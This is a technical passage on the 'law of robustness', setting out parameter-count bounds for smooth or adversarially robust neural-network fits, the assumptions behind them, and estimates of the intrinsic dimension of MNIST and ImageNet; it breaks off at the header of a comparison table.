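A lower bound of order nd exists for this kind of robustness, but it applies to the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which a model can produce every possible two-class labelling. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in any way, but no set of four points allows all 16 labellings.

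Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, considered models that can fit any labels on any n points more than 2δ apart and keep each label constant within a radius δ of its point. They proved that such a model has a VC dimension of at least about nd/2, where d is the input dimension. Fitting the points alone requires a VC dimension of only n, and some networks do it with a VC dimension of order n log n.

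The proof uses two balls to produce d arbitrary labels. We place d points around a centre, each a tiny distance along a different axis. However we label these points, a plane through the centre separates the positive ones from the negative ones. We then place a ball of radius δ on each side of the plane, so close to it that one contains all the positive points and the other all the negative ones. A model that labels both balls correctly therefore labels all d points correctly. With n training points we can build n/2 such clusters far apart, which gives nd/2 points with arbitrary labels.

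The two balls in each cluster almost touch, so ρ is close to 1. Kim and colleagues showed that the nd bound holds once ρ reaches √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.995 in 100 dimensions. Below that, their version of the argument gives a VC dimension of order n/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5 this is only 1.33n, with no factor of d.

Converting the VC dimension into a parameter count weakens the bound again. Results cited by Gao and colleagues show that a network with p parameters and H layers has a VC dimension of at most order Hp log p. A shallow network therefore needs nearly nd parameters, while one with H layers may need H times fewer. Depth affects Bubeck and Sellke's bound in much the same way. If depth can grow with p, the VC dimension can reach order p², and the lower bound drops to √(nd), or about 2,400 parameters in the example.

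### The average distance to the decision boundary

We can also require robustness on typical images instead of on every training image. *The Price of Robustness* takes this approach, partly because the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. A two-class classifier computes a score g(x) and outputs its sign, so dividing the score by 1,000 divides the Lipschitz constant by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The law of robustness avoids this problem by requiring the function to match labels of −1 and 1, which fixes its scale, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. We can't use the slope of the final output either, because the output jumps from −1 to 1 at the decision boundary.

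The paper therefore uses distances between inputs. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, and the class stability S is the average margin over the data distribution. Suppose that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, and that every classifier in some finite set mislabels at least a share R* of new inputs. Then, with high probability, any of these classifiers whose training error is at least ε below R* has

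S ≤ (1/ε) √(cp/(nd)), up to constants.

Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set, again roughly the number of parameters. The result assumes that p is at least n, and the limit on S never drops below order √(c/d). If p is about n, the average margin is at most of order 1/√d, or 0.1 in the example. A classifier that fits nearly every label with an average margin of order 1 needs p of order nd.

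No such law holds for the average slope, which narrower bumps can bring close to zero. Narrowing a bump barely changes its distance from a typical input, but using fewer parameters reduces that distance. If the model keeps only some of the coordinates, each bump becomes a long cylinder, and even a very thin cylinder passes closer to a typical input than a small ball does.

A classifier can have high class stability even if tiny changes to many training images flip their labels. In the example, a classifier could output 1 everywhere except within 0.01 of the 30,000 or so training points with label −1. A random input is about 1.1 away from the nearest of those points, so the average margin is about 1.1. But a change of 0.01 is enough to flip the classifier's output on any of those points, which make up half the training set. The average also includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, for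 which a large margin is no advantage.

The restriction to finite sets matters because two classifiers with nearly equal parameters can disagree on almost every input. With the score w·tanh(x), changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses almost every label. The proof of the original law requires that small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the function, so for infinite sets *The Price of Robustness* uses a stricter measure, the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. Moving an input by a distance r changes the score by at most r times that constant, so the ratio can't exceed the class stability. Rescaling the score doesn't change the ratio. The paper proves that a model with a high ratio and a near-perfect fit again needs p of order nd. This leaves open whether a model from an infinite set could have a high class stability and a low ratio with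 fewer parameters.

The paper also measured class stability in trained networks. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, and were trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The convolutional networks had widths from 128 to 1,024 and were trained only on CIFAR-10. All the networks fitted at least 99 per cent of their training labels. To estimate the margins, the experimenters ran several attacks on each test image and recorded the smallest change that altered the label. On CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off, although the fully connected networks reached only about 50 per cent accuracy.

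The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because their stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow ones needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99 per cent, while the widest needed only two. The extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage, because training keeps increasing the margins even after the labels are right. When all widths trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. It also rose at large widths when the experimenters extended the range to 16,384.

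These results support the claim that larger networks have larger margins, but they do not test the figure nd. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 values per image, nd is about 154 million. Stability was already levelling off by the largest fully connected network, which had about 36 million parameters. The paper's explanation is that even the best possible classifier has a finite average margin, so stability must eventually stop rising. We would also expect a plateau below nd if the relevant dimension of photographs is much smaller than 3,072, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

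### Robustness on new images

The most demanding target is a low robust test error, the share of new inputs for which some change within the radius r produces a wrong label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) showed that a classifier with no such errors exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearer class, which gives the correct label after any change smaller than r. Its score, the difference between the input's distances to the two classes divided by 2r, has a slope of at most 1/r.

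Such a smooth function may still take a huge number of parameters to compute. Li and colleagues proved that for some pairs of classes, every ReLU network with fewer than about (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant. The classes are 2ε apart, and the radius can be any fixed fraction of ε. The data distribution must be balanced, meaning no region gets much less than its share under a uniform distribution. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, 50,000 times the value of nd in the example. Yet a plane with about d weights separates the same two classes perfectly if nobody alters the inputs.

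These classes start from a grid with five positions along each of the first 99 coordinates, which has 5⁹⁹ points. Each point gets a random label, and its last coordinate is set slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below for the other. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right. But an attacker can move that coordinate to exactly 1/2, which erases the label, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the other 99 coordinates. The labels follow no pattern in those coordinates, so the network has to memorise most of them. If M parameters were enough for each way of assigning the labels, a single network with about M³ parameters could reproduce every assignment, and its VC dimension would be at most about M⁶. Reproducing every assignment requires a VC dimension of at least 5⁹⁹, so M must be at least about the sixth root of 5⁹⁹.

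Photographs are not like this, since their labels follow patterns that extend over many pixels. The theorem shows that nd parameters cannot guarantee robustness on new data in general, but it does not show that ImageNet is one of the hard cases. Li and colleagues also considered data on a curved k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space. They proved upper and lower bounds showing that the number of parameters needed then grows exponentially with k instead of d, and the bounds match up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. This result assumes that the attacker can only move an input along the surface, but an attacker who alters pixels freely can leave it.

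In practice, a network can be robust on its training images but much less robust on new ones. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training can reach nearly 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images while the robust test error stays large. They suspect that the networks are too small to express a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods instead. When they added dropout, which switches off random units during training, the gap between training and test results narrowed on two image datasets, and robust test accuracy improved. Since dropout adds no parameters, the size of the networks can't be the only obstacle.

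### What the usual ImageNet test measures

The usual ImageNet test measures robust accuracy on images the model has not trained on. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test resembles the target of Li and colleagues because it uses new images, but a model can score well without being robust on every image.

The theorems mostly use Euclidean distance, so we need to convert the radius. An image at the usual ImageNet size has 150,528 values, a number whose square root is about 388. If every value changes by 4/255, the Euclidean length of the change is 388 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1. The longest possible distance between two images, from all zeros to all ones, is about 388.

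The two kinds of radius allow different attacks. A Euclidean radius of 6.1 covers every change that the test permits, but it also allows forbidden changes, such as switching about 37 values from 0 to 1, which turns 12 black pixels white. A guarantee at this radius is therefore more than the test requires. The largest Euclidean ball that contains only permitted changes has a radius of 4/255, or 0.016, and a guarantee at that radius is far too weak for the test.

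The ratio ρ also depends on the kind of distance. Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of the ImageNet classes, the smallest separation was 0.180 after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. Half of that is 0.09, so a radius of 4/255 gives ρ ≈ 0.17. The exclusions are necessary because two identical images with different labels have a separation of zero, and no classifier can fit both. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 8 such cases among 40,000 images from ImageNet-1K.

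This ratio is far too large for robustness to need no extra parameters, but far too small for Gao and colleagues' nd bound, which applies only when the balls almost touch. Kim and colleagues' bound on the width of the first layer also holds for per-pixel changes. At ρ = 0.17 it requires about 4,600 units for the worst dataset, or roughly 700 million weights if each unit has its own weight for every input value. A convolutional layer can produce many more than 4,600 outputs from a few thousand shared weights, so the bound does not imply a large parameter count for the networks people use on images.

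The small radius also lowers the figure that follows from the law of robustness. If pixel values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a typical image would have length √(150,528/12) = 112 after subtracting the average image. The theorem scales this length to 1, so the attack of length 6.1 shrinks to about 0.054. A Lipschitz constant of 1/0.054, or about 18, is small enough to protect an image over that distance, so the required number of parameters, nd/L², falls from nd to about nd/340. Real pixel values are not independent, so the factor for photographs will differ, but the figure nd corresponds to protection over distances comparable to those between whole images, and the ImageNet test requires protection over a much shorter distance.

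Even the nd/340 minimum applies only to models that fit noisy training labels and are smooth everywhere. The test checks for neither property, so a model might pass it with fewer parameters. Having nd parameters would not ensure a good score either, because the constructions that succeed with that many protect only the training images.

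## Checking the assumptions about data, labels and network

Before using nd as the number of parameters for a smooth fit, we need to check that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, that the labels contain noise that the model fits, and that the network's weights are bounded. Without isoperimetry, about n parameters may be enough. Without noise, or with unbounded weights, a single parameter can be enough. Later work has relaxed several of these conditions, although some of the newer theorems cover only models with far fewer than nd parameters.

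### Inputs without isoperimetry

The factor d cannot apply to every dataset. In the earlier example of 60,000 points in 100 dimensions, adding 900 pixels that are black in every image raises the input dimension d to 1,000 but doesn't change the distances between images. A model can ignore the new pixels, so a smooth fit needs no more parameters than before.

The isoperimetry constant c in the theorem accounts for this. With c included, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/(cp)), so a fit with Lipschitz constant 1 needs about nd/c parameters. The blank pixels multiply both d and c by 10, so d/c stays at 100.

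We can test for a large c by measuring how much the images vary in a single direction. Isoperimetry limits the variance over the data of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 to 4c/d, by a calculation in Peter. Suppose the images' total variance is scaled to about 1, as in the theorem, and overall brightness accounts for a tenth of it. Then 4c/d is at least 0.1, so d/c is at most 40, however many pixels the images have.

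Some of this variation may come from differences between groups of images, such as night scenes and snow scenes. The theorem covers mixtures and requires isoperimetry only within each component. However, Bubeck and Sellke require the number of components k to satisfy 10⁴ k log(8k/δ) ≤ nε², where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With ten components, one per digit, and δ = 0.01, this requires about 900,000 training examples even at ε = 1, and MNIST has 60,000. The constant 10⁴ comes from loose estimates in the proof, so the law may well hold for MNIST, but the theorem as stated does not cover it.

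If we know only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L drops to √(n/p). Any two inputs are at most 2 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within 2L of its average. This limit does not tighten as the dimension grows, so the chance that a fixed function fits the labels is about exp(−n/L²) instead of exp(−nd/L²). Setting L = 1 gives p = n, so on the order of n parameters may be enough. But this weaker bound holds for every norm, including the one used in the ImageNet test, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value.

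This result appears in the published version of a paper first released as *How Many Data Are Needed for Robust Learning?* (Zhang, Wu and Huang, 2022). The published version cites the two-layer formula √(n/k) of Bubeck and colleagues to show that nobody can improve the bound in general. But k is the number of hidden units, and each unit has about d weights, so √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/p), the original law.

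Blank pixels are better evidence. Suppose only some multiple of log n pixel values vary and the rest are always black. Random points are still far enough apart for each to have its own smooth bump, and only about log n numbers are needed to specify each bump's centre. About n log n parameters are therefore enough for a smooth fit, however large d is.

### Too many examples for the space

Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model cannot avoid it. For any bounded inputs with noisy labels, a fit that beats the noise level by ε has a Lipschitz constant of order at least ε n^(1/d).

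A function with Lipschitz constant L is almost determined by its values at points about 1/L apart, and a ball in d dimensions has room for about L^d such points. If the number of training examples, n, is much larger than that, the function can't fit the noise in each label separately. Its training error then stays close to its expected error on new data, which is never below σ². For the training error to fall below σ² by a fixed margin, L^d must be at least of order n.

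For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 245 in 2 dimensions, 3 in 10 dimensions and 1.1 in 100 dimensions, so the bound matters only when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. In 100 dimensions, with the theorem's constants, the bound exceeds 1 only for more than 10²⁸⁰ examples. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the bound has the right order, by spreading n points through the ball and fitting their labels with a function of slope at most 2n^(1/d).

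More training examples make a smooth fit harder, but a smooth function may need very many of them to predict well. Zhang and colleagues studied learning methods restricted to functions with Lipschitz constant 1 in 100 dimensions. They proved that with fewer than 8 × 10⁵⁹ training examples, every such method has an average squared error on new inputs at least 0.25 above the noise level for some data distribution. This is a worst-case result, like the exponential lower bounds for robustness on new images.

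### A minimum for any noisy fit

Fitting below the noise level takes at least on the order of nε² parameters, ignoring logarithms, even if the function can be arbitrarily steep. Zhang and colleagues showed this, and Peter gave a self-contained proof. A function chosen in advance, with outputs between −1 and 1, matches the noise well enough with probability at most about exp(−nε²), whatever its slope. A model with p parameters gives about e^p functions to try, so p has to be about nε² before any of them is likely to match.

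For coin-flip labels and an exact fit, ε = 1 and the minimum number of parameters is of order n, so the counting rule is a theorem provided that each weight has ordinary precision. The networks of Vardi and colleagues need only √n parameters because each weight holds many digits. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, ε is 0.36 for an exact fit, and the minimum falls to about 0.13n, or 7,800 parameters for 60,000 examples.

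### Heavier tails, uneven groups and dependent images

Many distributions lie between isoperimetry and the bare assumption of bounded inputs. An example is a distribution whose coordinates are independent and have densities that fall off like exp(−|x|), more slowly than a Gaussian. Smooth functions of such inputs still stay close to their averages, but large deviations are more common:

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−√d t/(√c L)).

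This property is called exponential concentration. Bubeck and Sellke noted that their argument then gives a weaker law, in which the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n√d/p. The table compares the three assumptions for the example with 60,000 points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Inputs | Chance that a fixed function with slope L fits | Parameters needed for L = 1 |
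|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | exp(−nd/L²) | nd = 6 million |
| Exponential concentration | exp(−n√d/L) | n√d = 600,000 |
| Any bounded inputs | exp(−n/L²) | n = 60,000 |

Peter recovered the original formula √(nd/p) under exponential concentration, but only when p times its logarithmic factor is at most 61n. In the example, 61n is 3.7 million, which is less than nd, and the gap widens as d grows. The theorem therefore does not show that a smooth fit needs nd parameters. For larger models, the weaker law still applies, which requires n√d parameters.

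Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Peter constructed a dataset with exponentially many independent coordinates and a model that can select any one of them. Each coordinate has a tiny chance of taking large values with the right signs on all n examples, but there are so many that one almost certainly does. The function that uses this coordinate fits the labels below the noise level with a smaller slope than the law allows. In this construction the logarithm of the number of functions is more than 2²⁸ times n, so exactly where the law stops holding is still unknown.

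The result covers log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm. These include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex shapes. For log-concave data in general, current proofs give a bound on the slope that is weaker by a further factor of √(log d), and the data's variance must not be much larger than 1/d in any direction. Photographs with large differences in brightness would violate both this variance condition and isoperimetry.

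Peter's result for uneven mixtures has no such limit on model size. The original theorem uses one constant c for every component, so a single widely spread group of images weakens the whole bound. Suppose 99 per cent of images come from a component with c = 1 and 1 per cent from a component with c = 100. The original theorem must use c = 100, which gives a requirement of nd/100. Peter showed that it is enough to use the weighted average, 1.99, which raises the requirement to about nd/2. This result requires that the labels depend on the component only through the image, and that there are enough examples, about 50 in this case, for the sample to reflect the proportions of the mixture.

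Peter also modeled dependent inputs, such as successive video frames, as a Markov chain, in which each input depends only on the one before it. The formula √(nd/p) still holds because the label noise is independent given the inputs. However, the theorem applies only if p times its logarithmic factor is at most nε√γ/2,709, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the influence of past inputs fades. This allows fewer than one parameter per 2,700 examples, so the result does not support the claim that a classifier needs nd parameters for dependent images.

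### What counts as noise in the labels

Without label noise, the number of training examples places no lower limit on the number of parameters. Suppose each label is the value of the first pixel. The function f(x) = x_1 has Lipschitz constant 1 and fits any number of examples. More generally, if a smooth function produces the labels and the model can compute that function, the model can fit any amount of data. A useful lower bound therefore requires labels that no function of the image predicts exactly.

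This condition is hard to check on curated datasets. ImageNet stores one label per photograph, but the noise level depends on how much the label would vary if annotators labeled the same photograph many times. Disagreement between annotators would count as noise, but a consistent mistake would not. If annotators always called a certain breed of dog by the wrong name, the model would have to learn that name as part of the pattern.

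Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret σ² as the difficult part of the learning problem. They suggest measuring it by the error rate of reasonably good models on new, unaltered images, which is a couple of per cent for MNIST. Zhang and colleagues instead justify the assumption by mislabelling, citing an estimate that about 3.3 per cent of the data in the most-cited datasets is wrong. These measures differ because a model may fail on an unusual image whose label is clear, and that failure would not count as noise in the theorem.

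The amount of label noise changes the estimate considerably. If a share q of two-class labels is flipped at random, σ² = 4q(1 − q). A model that fits every label has ε = σ², so the requirement becomes σ²nd/L², while the plain figure nd omits the factor σ². In the example with L = 1, flipping 3.3 per cent of the labels reduces the requirement from 6 million parameters to about 770,000, and flipping 2 per cent reduces it to about 470,000.

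These reduced figures also assume that the dimension is large enough. Bubeck and Sellke require d to be at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε². For an exact fit with 2 per cent of labels flipped, L = 1 and c = 1, d must be at least about 13 times an unspecified constant. If d is too small, their proof still gives the bound with ε in place of ε/σ, but the requirement falls to σ⁴nd, or about 37,000 parameters in the example. A small effective dimension can therefore lower the estimate through both the factor d and the noise term.

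The law sets no minimum number of parameters for a model that does not fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training early could produce such a model. If 3.3 per cent of the labels are wrong, this would mean accepting a training accuracy of about 96.7 per cent, with the errors falling on the mislabelled images.

Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law might hold without noise. Their proof concerns whether any setting of the parameters gives a smooth fit. To prove a law without noise, one would have to show that training fails to find a smooth fit that exists, which requires analyzing the training procedure.

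### Classification losses and several outputs

The original law uses squared error, while most classifiers train on cross-entropy. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for any bounded loss that changes no faster than the model's output. This version limits the gap between a model's average training loss and its expected loss on new data to order L√(cp/(nd)), plus terms that shrink as n grows. If the training loss is ε below the expected loss, and n is large enough to ignore the other terms, L must be at least of order ε√(nd/(cp)).

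The lowest expected cross-entropy loss depends on how unpredictable the labels are. If 10 per cent of two-class labels are flipped, no model can have an expected loss below 0.325. A model that reaches 0.05 on the training set therefore has a gap of at least 0.275 between its training and expected loss, so the bound applies if the scores stay within a fixed range. However, training on cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores apart, which can raise L without making the predicted label easier to change.

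Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) proved the law directly for Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared error and, when each label assigns all the probability to one class, cross-entropy. For every loss in the family, the expected loss splits into a part caused by the noise and a part caused by the distance from the best prediction. The proof for squared error relies on the same split.

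A classifier with K classes has K outputs, which weakens the known bounds. According to Peter, the bound of Das and colleagues on the Lipschitz constant contains a factor of 1/K, and the number of examples it requires grows as K³. The parameter requirement depends on the square of the Lipschitz constant, so the factor of 1/K divides that requirement by K², which is one million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. For squared error, Peter improved the factor to 1/√K, which divides the requirement by only 1,000, and removed the dependence of the sample size on K.

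The loss disappears if we measure smoothness by the square root of the sum of the squares of the K outputs' separate Lipschitz constants. If each of 1,000 outputs has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, this combined measure is about 3.2. The Lipschitz constant of the whole list of outputs can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 3.2, depending on whether the outputs change at the same places and in the same directions. Peter also removed the loss for this ordinary Lipschitz constant when the noise is independent of the image. Such independence is unlikely for photographs, because annotators disagree more about some images than others. None of these results multiplies the requirement by K, so they give no reason to count a separate equation for each class when estimating the size of a smooth model.

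### Weights of unlimited size

If weights can be arbitrarily large, one parameter can store a whole dataset. A long enough numbered list of smooth functions contains a close approximation to every smooth function on the input space. A model with a single parameter a could output the function numbered a, blending neighbouring functions when a is not a whole number. For any well-separated dataset, some value of a then gives a smooth fit. The proof of the law does not cover this model because a would need an enormous range, which would require too many grid points.

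Bubeck and Sellke showed that a three-layer neural network can do something similar. Their construction has four steps:

1. Divide the sphere into 2^d cells according to whether each coordinate is positive or negative. If n is at most 2^d/100, at least three quarters of the random training points are very likely to be alone in their cells and away from the boundaries.
2. List all 2^(2^d) ways of giving each cell a label of −1 or 1. For each of them, choose a function that has the right value in every cell and changes only in thin strips along the boundaries. The strips are wide enough to keep the Lipschitz constant at order d^1.5.
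3. Write each function as a two-layer network. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem makes this possible, because it builds any continuous function of several variables from sums and functions of one variable.
4. Place all these one-variable functions on separate stretches of a single activation function. Fixed shifts select the right stretch, and a third layer uses the adjustable parameter a to select one function from the list.

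The resulting network has one adjustable parameter, which can be set so that the network matches at least three quarters of the random labels. In 100 dimensions, the construction works for up to about 10²⁸ examples. With p = 1, the law would require a slope of order √(nd), or about 10¹⁵, whereas the network's slope is of order 1,000. But the parameter must be able to take 2^(2^100) whole-number values, which requires about 10³⁰ binary digits.

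No computer could store such a weight, so the example does not affect estimates for real networks. It shows that the theorem needs some limit on weight size once a network has three layers. The activation function is very unusual, and Bubeck and Sellke could not describe it explicitly. They left open whether ordinary ReLU networks with three layers and unlimited weights can violate the law.

### Two-layer networks and kinks

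Bubeck and colleagues' original conjecture allowed weights of any size in networks with one hidden layer. In 2020 they could prove it for any activation only when the number of examples n was close to the dimension d. For activations that are polynomials of degree r, they proved it when n was about d^r. They also proved a version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a cruder quantity computed from the size of the weights. The universal law left the conjecture open because it holds only for bounded weights.

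Large weights are a problem for the proof because they can cancel. The units 10⁶ ReLU(x) and −10⁶ ReLU(x) add up to zero, so a network can contain huge weights and still compute a very smooth function. A grid of weight settings would have to cover all these cases. Shmalo avoided this problem in July 2026 by counting the functions that networks compute instead of the weights that produce them.

A ReLU unit bends along one hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the input space in two. Shmalo first combined all units that bend along the same hyperplane, which removes exact cancellations. At a typical point on one of the remaining hyperplanes, no other unit bends, so the other units are linear near that point and cannot cancel the bend. If the remaining unit has coefficient α, with its weight vector scaled to length 1, the slope across the hyperplane changes by α. In a function with Lipschitz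 constant L, the slope must stay between −L and L, so α is at most 2L in size.

Two units on nearby hyperplanes illustrate the limit. The function 10⁶ ReLU(x) − 10⁶ ReLU(x − 10⁻⁶) is 0 for negative x and 1 for x above 10⁻⁶, so the large coefficients almost cancel there, but its slope between the two kinks is 10⁶.

On the sphere, the limit on the coefficient also depends on how far the hyperplane lies from the centre, but the argument is the same. Every smooth network therefore has an equivalent form with limited weights, and these forms fit on a finite grid. The rest of the proof follows the earlier counting argument and shows that the Lipschitz constant is of order at least √(n/k), up to one logarithmic factor, for k hidden units and any piecewise linear activation with a fixed number of pieces. The inputs must come from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a sphere in at least three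 dimensions. On a circle, each kink consists of only two points, so there may be no typical point at which to isolate a unit. Shmalo found four units on a circle whose kinks nearly cancel although their coefficients are large.

The proof counts the hyperplanes along which the function bends, which weakens its bound for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer with 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions can bend along 802,816 hyperplanes, even though the positions share their weights. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K, √(n/k) is then only about 1.3, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The universal law counts each shared weight once and can give a much stronger bound, but it requires bounded weights.

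The conjecture remains open for general smooth activations. With a smooth activation ψ, the two units in (ψ(z + h) − ψ(z))/h have weights that grow without limit as h shrinks, but their sum approaches the derivative of ψ and can stay smooth, with no kinks that would show the weights are large. For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proved the conjectured bound only for networks with one, two or three hidden units, and the proof for three units requires a condition on the dimension.

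### Compressed networks and models that stay non-robust

Knowledge distillation trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. The law still applies to the small network because it covers every setting of that network's weights, including those found by distillation.

Pruning is slightly different, because the choice of which weights to keep can also store information about the training data. If we keep a million weights out of a billion, the logarithmic factor in the theorem for sparse weights rises from about 22 to about 43 for 32-digit parameters, since the logarithm of a billion is about 21. The minimum number of remaining weights can therefore fall by at most about half.

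Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) made this more precise, as Peter reports. Their effective parameter count includes the mutual information between the training data and the pruning mask (the list of weights to keep), which measures how much the data reveals about the mask. If we choose the mask at random before seeing the data, the mutual information is zero, and only the remaining weights count. A mask chosen after training can add to the count. If we keep a million weights out of a billion, there are about e^7,900,000 possible masks, so the mask can add at most about 7.9 million.

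A model can also have enough parameters and still not be robust, depending on how it uses them. The random-feature models of Bombari and colleagues are an example. According to Peter, the same work also studied neural tangent kernel models, which replace a network with a linear approximation around its random initial weights and train the approximation's weights. With an even activation, which gives the same output for z and −z, these models reached the robustness that the law allows once they had about nd parameters.

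## Choosing the dimension, and testing the estimate on MNIST

To estimate the size of a smooth model as nd, we need a value for d. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, so each extra unit of d adds 60,000 parameters. The number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, 784, is an upper limit on d. The bump function stores a copy of the training set and can be as smooth as the distances between the images allow. It needs 785 numbers per image, or 4.7 × 10^7 in total.

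Fewer than 784 numbers may be enough to describe a handwritten digit, because most combinations of 784 pixel values look like static. We can turn one handwritten 7 into another by changing the slant, the stroke thickness, the length of the bar and a limited number of other features. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law of robustness still holds if we replace d with an effective dimension, which counts such directions of variation. Most researchers call this count the intrinsic dimension.

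### Estimating the dimension from nearest neighbours

If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat surface the number grows fourfold, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^m. The distances from an image to its nearest neighbours therefore carry information about m. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator with three steps:

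1. For each image x, find the k most similar images and record their Euclidean distances from x, in order, as T_1 to T_k.
2. For each neighbour closer than the k-th, compute log(T_k/T_j), and average these k − 1 logarithms.
3. Average the results over all n images and take the reciprocal.

As a formula, the estimate is

m = [ (1/(n(k − 1))) Σ_i Σ_j log(T_k(x_i)/T_j(x_i)) ]^(−1).

This works because the volume of an m-dimensional ball is proportional to the m-th power of its radius. If a random point in a ball of radius T_k lies at distance T_j from the centre, the share of the ball's volume closer to the centre is (T_j/T_k)^m. This share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its negative logarithm averages 1, and log(T_k/T_j) averages 1/m.

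For example, if an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 5, 7.4 and 10, the two logarithms are 0.69 and 0.30. Their average is 0.50, which gives a dimension of 2. If the distances are 9, 9.5 and 10, the average is 0.078 and the dimension is about 13. Blank pixels don't affect the result because they leave the distances unchanged.

With k = 3, 5, 10 and 20, Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of MNIST as 7, 11, 12 and 13, and that of ImageNet as 26, 38, 43 and 43. Bubeck and Sellke summarise these results as slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet.

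Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial photographs of dogs. Their image generator turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture, so fixing all but ten of the numbers produces images with at most ten dimensions. The estimates for these images settled near 10. When more numbers were left free, the estimates were lower than the count of free numbers. Depending on k, the estimates for 10,000 images ranged from 16 to 28 with 32 free numbers, and from 20 to 32 with either 64 or 128.

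A second test rules out the explanation that those images really had fewer dimensions than free numbers. When Pope and colleagues added random noise with 256 dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were only 20 to 28. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, they were 136 to 197.

The estimates are too low because even nearest neighbours are far apart in high dimensions. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2^m times as many images, or about 10^12 times as many for m = 40. With any realistic number of images, a neighbourhood covers a large part of the dataset, and the formula's assumption that images are evenly spread no longer holds. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) gives the same reason why such methods are inaccurate on finite samples.

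### Newer estimates

One remedy is to calibrate the estimator on artificial data of known dimension. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used Gaussian samples of the same size as the dataset. On spheres with 10 to 40 dimensions, their estimator gave the correct dimension, while older estimators, including the one Pope and colleagues used, underestimated it by more as the dimension grew. For individual MNIST digits, the old and new estimates range from 13 to 31, and the new ones are higher.

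Ong and colleagues checked these values by training networks to compress each digit into a list of numbers and then rebuild it. When the lists were as long as the new estimates, the error was about a sixth lower than when they were as long as an older method's estimates. Longer lists did not reduce the error further. However, the longest list they tried had 31 numbers, so the check cannot rule out a much higher dimension.

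Angles between neighbours provide further evidence of the dimension, because the angles between random directions cluster more tightly around 90 degrees as the dimension grows. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) combined angles with distances in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, and estimated dimensions of about 14 for the digit 7 and 20 for the digit 3. For two ImageNet classes, koalas and butterflies, their estimates ranged from 21 to 59, depending on how the method treated the average angle.

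Differences in contrast caused much of this spread. When Huang and colleagues gave every koala photograph the same average brightness and contrast, one version of their estimate rose from 25 to 72 and another from 45 to 70. This adjustment can only remove directions of variation, so either the original estimates were too low or the new ones are too high. A test on artificial data favours the first explanation. The older version of the method gave 23 for 70-dimensional data with varying amplitude, and 72 after the amplitude differences were removed.

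Much higher estimates come from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) added a tiny amount of noise to an image and used the model to compute the direction to move the noisy image to make it more probable. Close to the surface on which the real images lie, this direction points straight back to the surface. They repeated this with four noisy copies of the image per pixel and counted how many dimensions the resulting directions spanned. If they span 700 of the 784 dimensions, the other 84 run along the surface, so the estimate is 84.

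The method gave estimates of 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that on MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) closely followed the same approach and also found 66 for the digit 1, but only 104 for the digit 9. When different images give different estimates, Stanczuk and colleagues recommend using the largest, which may explain part of the difference from other methods.

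| Method | MNIST | ImageNet | nd for MNIST |
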